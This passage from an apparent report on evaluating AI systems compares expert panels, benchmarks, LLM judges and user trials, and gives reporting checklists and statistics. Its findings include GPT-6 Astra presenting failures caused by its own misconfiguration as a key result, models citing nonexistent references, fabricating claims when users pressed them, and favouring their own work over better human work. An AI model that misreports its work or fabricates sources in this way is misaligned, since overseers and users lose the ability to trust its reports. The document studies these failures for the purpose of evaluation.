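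OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how software settings affected the score of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so the model had to keep working out each game again. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the record raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own runs with GPT-6 Astra suggest a similar effect.

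Press reports then compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard software. With the standard software, Astra scored 62.7 percent, still a very large improvement over Sol.

A benchmark's organizers can at least run both set-ups and publish the results side by side, as ARC Prize now does, but a panel can't hold the same conversation twice. If one panelist uses the chatbot app and another uses a plain interface that keeps no memory, they may report different abilities without knowing why.

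### Three remedies

The easiest remedy is to repeat the fixed core of a structured session several times, always in new conversations. Repeats on one day measure random variation, and repeats on a later date can reveal an update. But a few repeats of a single question are not enough to distinguish a change from chance. For example, a system might fail a question once in ten attempts in March and four times in ten in June. If nothing had changed and the five failures had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 30 percent of the time. The same rise across a core of 20 questions, from 20 failures in 200 attempts to 80, would be far too large to attribute to chance, but experts would have to grade 400 replies. A fixed core also reveals only the flaws its questions were written to test for, and developers may train on it once it is public.

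A second, independent panel tests whether the verdict depends on who the panelists are. It should know the first panel's conditions but not its findings. Evaluators' lists of flaws often overlap little, so different lists would not mean that either panel was wrong. Each panel should then try to reproduce the flaws that only the other found. Adding a second panel roughly doubles the cost, and a small field may have no second group of experts, or only one that shares the first group's assumptions. If the second panel meets months later, an update to the AI system could also explain the difference. Asking the same fixed core of questions on both dates would help to detect such a change.

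Automated judges calibrated to experts make the grading cheaper to repeat. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior experts about how they assess AI answers and turned the interviews into written standards. Other experts used the standards to label a set of answers, and the researchers adjusted a language-model judge until it reproduced those labels.

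The method was tested on AI answers about the news. Two experts sorted cited sources into six types with an agreement of .83, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and the judge's F1 score against the final expert labels was .81. F1 is 1 only if the judge finds every case of a label and never applies it wrongly. The experts' agreement on whether an answer was politically neutral was .72, and the judge's F1 was .86. The judge was weaker on whole answers, where its ratings of source quality correlated with the experts' at only .37. Judges that AI coding agents built without expert guidance did worse, at .14 and .16, but those agents had received only a minimal task description and no expert labels.

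The researchers have a commercial interest in these results. All of them are affiliated with Forum AI, which evaluates AI systems for a monthly fee, and Goldfarb is a co-founder, according to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025). Forum AI's investors include the venture fund of Perplexity, an AI company. Forum AI keeps its test sets private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

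Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel might have produced different standards, and that giving each answer one final label hides disagreement among experts. Their judge is a language model that grades existing answers. It doesn't follow up on suspicious explanations, so it can replace some of a panel's grading but not its questioning. An update to the model can also change its grades, so organizers should test it on a stored set of expert-graded answers before each use.

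The remedies work best together. Goldfarb and colleagues keep about 65 percent of their prompts from one round to the next and replace the rest. A panel could similarly repeat a core set of questions to allow comparison over time, and use free questioning to look for new flaws.

### What to report

These remedies work only if the second team knows what the first one did. Abraham and Bucknall point to two existing formats for reporting evaluations, STREAM and Audit Cards. Xuan and colleagues add details that matter for interactive tests, such as the stopping rule and what the system retains between attempts. The list below adapts these ideas to a live panel.

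| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact dated name, the date and time of each conversation, and whether panelists used an app or a programming interface |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning setting, length limits, any instructions given to the model, and whether it remembers earlier conversations |
| Tools | Search, code and file access, and any software that manages the model's memory |
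| Briefing | Who the panelists were, what they read and practiced beforehand, and what they knew about the system |
| Time | Minutes spent on the core and on free questioning, and the number of questions in each |
| Transcripts | Every conversation in full and in order, including repeats and abandoned attempts |
| Stopping rule | When panelists had to leave a topic or end the session, and whether they set the rule beforehand |
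| Findings | Every suspected flaw, including those that one person reported or the panel rejected, with the number of attempts and failures |
| Rating rules | The rubric, the treatment of vague replies, each person's original scores and the method of combining them |

Organizers sometimes can't publish material from a session because it has to stay secret. Transcripts may contain patients' details or instructions for causing harm, and publishing the core questions would let developers train on them. Contracts can also be an obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms that forbid benchmarking or could be read that way, so organizers should settle permission before the session. Planning can avoid some of these problems. Chang and colleagues gave their participants invented patient notes, which made the dataset easier to publish.

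If the panel has to withhold something, its report should name what is missing and say why. The organizers can show the withheld material to a second team in confidence. They can also publish a hash of the transcript file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone who later receives the transcripts can use it to check that they are the ones the panel graded.

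## How expert verdicts compare with benchmark scores

Complete transcripts let a second team check what a panel found, but the panel's verdict may still differ from the system's benchmark scores. The panel may have noticed a weakness the benchmark can't detect, or drawn a firm conclusion from a few unusual questions. Evaluators have tested a few systems with both panels and benchmarks. In some cases experts questioned the system live, and in others they only graded finished work.

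### Two systems that tie on an index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, uses both methods. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Its staff also give models tasks from their own jobs and grade the finished work by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie at the top of the index. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent in the hand grading, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

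Hong describes several recurring faults. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Most benchmarks would miss the first three faults, because whoever writes a benchmark has already chosen the question and decided which result matters. Because of the fourth, a language model grading these tasks might have ranked the AI work above the better human work.

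*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in October in which GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The staff graded only the finished work. A live panelist could have asked why so many runs returned no answer, to see whether GPT-6 Astra would recognize its mistake.

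According to Mantell and Stewart, each model in that round got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. The score is the share of rubric items the work met. Hong and colleagues stress that a task scored at 65 percent is still a failed task, because Epoch would reject such work from an employee or send it back for revision. A model may earn its points on the easier items. For example, a pilot experiment can have working code, clear charts and a tidy summary but still be useless because its main finding comes from a faulty setting.

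The 17-point gap between the newer models is less certain than it looks, because the October round had only 11 tasks. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average gap over 11 tasks has a standard error of 30/√11, or about 9 points. A gap of 17 points is slightly less than twice that, so chance could occasionally produce it between equally good models. The graders were also judging models that might replace them. They know the work better than outsiders do, but they may be strict with an approach that differs from their own.

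The two methods had agreed more closely in October. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65 percent in the hand grading, and their index scores were 166 and 169. However, comparing the two rounds is not a good way to measure progress, because Epoch drops tasks that the models have mastered. It removed a basic chart-making task after Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Dropping mastered tasks keeps the test informative but lowers the average score.

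The choice of tasks can reverse the order of two models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks, although they call it bad at software engineering. They selected fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design, finance and law, and left out others, such as government and real estate. An organization whose work resembles Epoch's has reason to prefer Epoch's verdict, but a law firm may not.

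Tasks with clear instructions also leave out part of most jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three benchmarks of paid work, including GDPval. Brand and Burnham expect systems with higher scores to be more useful, but they do not expect the scores to show that a system can do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

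Feedback does not always make a weak draft usable. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, an earlier, partly interactive trial, staff gave Claude Opus 4.5 two rounds of comments on an article it wrote from supplied data. The result looked acceptable on the surface but had so many style and accuracy problems that the researcher would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

### What two mathematicians added to a record score

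Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* combines a benchmark with live use by experts. Google commissioned the evaluation of this 2025 model, and Epoch kept editorial control. The model scored 29 percent on the first three tiers of FrontierMath and 10 percent on Tier 4, both records at the time. Each problem has a short final answer, which the model had a single turn to give.

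Two professional mathematicians, Paata Ivanisvili and Dan Romik, then tried the model on problems of their own choosing. Some of Ivanisvili's problems turned into long discussions. Although the model had taken the lead on the benchmark, both mathematicians considered it a helpful research assistant broadly level with the best alternatives.

The most useful finding was that, in six of Ivanisvili's eight tests, the model cited works that did not exist or did not contain the claimed result. He concluded that he would have to check every reference by hand. GPT-5 Pro did much better on the same problems. FrontierMath can't measure this difference because it scores only the final answer.

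Romik, by contrast, asked for a proof in number theory and a survey of a famous open problem, and the references appeared accurate. One was a recent paper he had not known about. A panel of Romik alone might have listed citations as a strength. Epoch AI found several false citations in its own tests, which supports Ivanisvili's warning. Neither mathematician, however, asked enough questions to estimate how often the model invents a source.

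The commentary also covered tasks that have no short answer to score. Ivanisvili gave the model a problem that mathematicians had only recently solved, and it correctly identified the main obstacle, though he doubted the model's ideas for overcoming it. Romik asked the model to find errors in a graduate textbook he had written. Many of the errors it reported were not real, apparently because it had misread the file, but it caught a logical error in his comments on a proof. As in CheckMate, a system could be useful without being reliably correct.

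Epoch's staff found another weakness by reading the model's finished answers. They gave it a puzzle from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, in which a snail must cross a board with hidden monsters. The model gave the correct answer, 3, in four of ten attempts, but its reasoning was completely wrong each time. A benchmark that scored only final answers would have recorded a 40 percent success rate. The puzzle was public when Google trained the model, so the model may have memorized the answer.

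The benchmark gave a better picture of progress than some of the live tests. Romik set the model two hard problems of his own, and it failed the second, which o3-mini, an older model, had once solved. Anyone who saw only that exchange might have thought the newer model was worse. FrontierMath's 338 private problems also let Epoch look for patterns. Problem writers had rated how much background knowledge, precision and creativity each problem in the first three tiers required. The model did worse on problems that needed more precision or background knowledge, with correlations of −0.24 and −0.22, while the correlation with creativity was only −0.09. These relationships are weak, since a correlation of −0.24 accounts for about 6 percent of the variation, but two people with a dozen or so problems could not have detected them.

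In Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, which xAI commissioned, Grok 4 scored 88 percent on three sets of high-school competition problems, compared with 85 percent for the previous leaders. Two mathematicians who used the model thought it might be the best available for searching the mathematical literature, a skill that none of the three competitions tests.

Current models have overtaken both systems on benchmarks, but problems with references have lasted longer, as First Proof's reviewers found with GPT-6 Astra.

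### A meeting where the experts struggled

Live questioning can also make a system look better than its score. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* describes how Epoch AI brought 30 mathematicians to Berkeley, California, for a weekend in May 2025. They worked in groups of six, trying to write problems that they could solve but OpenAI's o4-mini could not. The problems were for FrontierMath's hardest tier, and each one that met this standard earned its author $7,500.

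The mathematicians found ten such problems. If each person worked eight hours a day, each problem took 48 hours of expert time. Ken Ono, who helped lead the meeting, gave o4-mini a question he considered suitable for a PhD student. He watched it read the literature, try a simpler version and reach a correct solution in about ten minutes.

A month earlier, o4-mini had solved only about 20 percent of the problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers. The mathematicians had a harder task than that score might suggest, because they had to invent new problems over a weekend and know the answers themselves. They may also have remembered the model's most striking successes best. Nobody reported how many problems the groups tried, so the ten failures don't give a failure rate.

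The participants also worried about being too impressed. Yang Hui He, another of the mathematicians, said that o4-mini had mastered "proof by intimidation" because it stated everything with such confidence. The risk was smaller at the meeting, where the question writers knew the answers, than for someone asking the same system an open question. Ono works as a freelance consultant for Epoch AI, so he was not an outside observer.

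Later results support the mathematicians' high opinion of these systems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the tier the mathematicians were writing problems for. When Epoch tested Deep Think, OpenAI had the questions and solutions for 30 of the tier's 50 problems. But a 98 percent score means 49 correct answers, so GPT-6 Astra failed at most one of the 20 problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have.

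Experts can also underrate a system by mistaking a correct answer for an error, as happened in TheoPhysEval.

### Error rates need large samples

A session of 20 questions can miss a rare flaw, and it is also a poor way to compare how often two systems make a common error. Suppose one system invents an answer to 30 percent of the questions it should decline, and another does so for 20 percent. If a panel asks each system 20 such questions, the worse system will do at least as well as the better one about 29 percent of the time.

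In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) calculates that detecting a 10-point difference between error rates in this range takes about 292 cases per condition. He made the calculation for mistakes by an automatic scorer, but the arithmetic is the same for a system's mistakes. Comparing two systems would therefore take 584 questions in total, or almost 49 hours of a panel's time at five minutes per question.

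Crayton asked six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, about cities, films and scientists that did not exist. A reply counted as an error if it made a specific claim about the invented subject. He then gave the models different follow-ups to the same earlier reply. After a neutral request to reconsider, they made such claims in 40 percent of 300 replies. When the user insisted that the subject existed and asked for an answer without hedging, the rate was 47 percent.

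Those figures come from a language model that applied a written rubric. The study's automatic scoring system, which combined fixed rules with another language model, gave 40 and 51 percent, an effect of 11 points from the pressure instead of 7. The automatic system was further off for a milder follow-up that only expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. It gave an increase of 9.3 points, while the rubric-based labels gave 2.3 points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

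This happened even though the automatic system looked accurate overall, with an F1 score of .916 in a separate check. In that check, it wrongly flagged 2.6 to 33.3 percent of acceptable replies, depending on the follow-up. A larger sample would have made the estimate look more precise without correcting its bias.

Experts can help here by grading a sample of the stored replies, without asking hundreds of questions themselves. If they grade replies to the same questions under each follow-up, they can check whether the automatic scorer makes more mistakes after one follow-up than another. Crayton's comparison labels also came from language models, so human grading would have strengthened his check.

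### What happens when the public asks

Experts tend to ask clear questions and know which facts a system needs, but members of the public often do not. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten medical scenarios each, covering conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and a blood clot in the lungs. Participants decided what care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three physicians had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

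The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which a language model played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
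|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9 percent | 56.3 percent |
| A simulated patient using the models | 60.7 percent | 57.3 percent |
| People using the models | Under 34.5 percent | Under 44.2 percent |

The chatbots had almost all the necessary medical knowledge, but people who used them chose the right care about as often as the control group, which did not use them. The control group's odds of naming conditions correctly were 1.76 times as high as those of the chatbot users.

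Much of that knowledge was lost in the conversations. The models named a relevant condition in about 69 percent of them on average, compared with 94.9 percent when they saw the full scenario. At most 34.5 percent of the participants' final answers included one, so the larger drop came after the models gave their advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the user began with only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them relevant, and the participants were poor at choosing among them.

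The models caused some of the failures themselves. For example, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Scores on medical exam questions did not predict these failures. The researchers matched 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, to the ten scenarios and scored the models on them. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20 percent of its users succeeded. Across models and scenarios, exam scores and user success rates were largely uncorrelated.

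Tests with simulated patients predicted real people's results little better. For choosing care with GPT-4o, a 10-point higher score with simulated patients was associated with a score only about 3 points higher among real people. For naming conditions, the two scores were unrelated. The simulated patients also behaved too consistently. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right care or none did.

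A panel of physicians would probably have missed the problem too. A physician describing a sudden, severe headache to a chatbot will mention how quickly it began, because that detail can point to a bleed, and will recognize the right diagnosis in a list of three. Such skillful questioning brings the result closer to what the model can do alone. Having the physicians act as patients may not help, because they would still know which symptoms matter. An expert panel can judge whether the advice is sound, but only a trial with ordinary users can show whether they get that advice and follow it.

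Even professionals may not benefit from a capable model. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than physicians without one, and worse than the model alone. Diagnosing cases with a model is a different task from testing the model for flaws.

The study has limitations. The data come from August to October 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants were not ill, so they felt none of the urgency of a real emergency. They named only 1.33 conditions on average, and an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the physicians' list. If the models named more conditions when they answered alone, they had more chances to match. This could explain part of the gap in naming conditions but not the gap in choosing care.

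Other trials measure how much a system helps people with their work. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. An expert panel could have judged Fable 5 the better model, but it could not have measured how much faster people worked with it. The pilot used a single task, so the figure may be quite different for other work.

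### Which method suits which weakness

No method came out ahead for every kind of weakness. The table shows which one to try first.

| Weakness | First method to try | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| References that don't exist or don't support the claim | Live session | An expert knows the literature and can ask about a doubtful source |
| Correct answers with faulty reasoning | Live session or expert grading | A score based on final answers gives full credit |
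| Poor judgment about which findings matter | Expert grading of whole projects | There is no single reference answer |
| Inventing facts when the system doesn't know | Benchmark | Measuring the rate takes hundreds of questions |
| Small differences between two systems | Benchmark | Both systems face the same questions |
| Failing to draw out what a user has left unsaid | User trial | An expert supplies the missing facts without being asked |
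| Advice that people misunderstand or ignore | User trial | An expert already knows which advice to follow |
| Failing to save people time | User trial | The answer depends on how people work with the system |

Once someone has discovered a weakness, a benchmark can become the better way to measure it. After Ivanisvili noticed the false references, anyone could have asked the model for 300 sources and counted how many existed. A benchmark could then track that rate in every new version while experts looked for other weaknesses.

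Experts can also explain a puzzling benchmark score. Epoch AI reports that Grok 4 did unexpectedly badly when MathArena tested it on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The graders noticed that many of its responses contained little more than a final answer, although the task was to write a proof. With a short prompt that xAI had used in training, its score rose from 12 to 21 percent. This was still poor, but part of the original failure had come from the form of the answers instead of the mathematics.

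User trials don't have to cost more than a panel. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298. They also needed seven physicians to write the scenarios and set the standard, and staff to build and run the study. An organization with a small budget could have a panel choose the most worrying situations and then test only those with the public.

### Whether a panel's verdict predicts later performance

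A buyer who reads a panel's verdict wants to know how the system will perform in use, but no published study appears to have tested whether expert panels predict this. Bean and colleagues tested whether exam questions and simulated patients predict results with real users, but they did not test an expert panel. The two mathematical evaluations compare expert comments with benchmark scores from the same period, and Epoch's staff grading measures performance on the chosen tasks, not what happens after an organization adopts a model.

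One of Epoch AI's trials includes checkable predictions. After judging that Claude Opus 4.5's article wasn't good enough to use, the researcher gave a 5 percent chance that an AI system would write one that was by the end of 2026, and a 50 percent chance by late 2028 or early 2029. He gave a 10 percent chance for 2026 that a system could copy a finished article onto Epoch's website and newsletter. These forecasts are about future models, but a panel could make similar ones about the system it has just questioned, such as how many of the system's next 200 answers to customers will contain a serious error.

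Such forecasts are hard to test across systems because there are few systems to compare. With the six models in Epoch's trials, the correlation between a panel's scores and later performance would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, or 0.63 with ten models. Developers may also replace the models before enough people have used them. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and by November Epoch was grading GPT-6.2 Astra.

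Researchers could get more data from the same models by comparing results for each task. Bean and colleagues had 30 combinations of model and scenario. A later team could have physicians question each of three models live about the same ten scenarios and predict how many members of the public would choose the right care when using each model. Members of the public would then use the models, and the researchers would compare their results with the physicians' predictions, the exam scores and the results from simulated patients.
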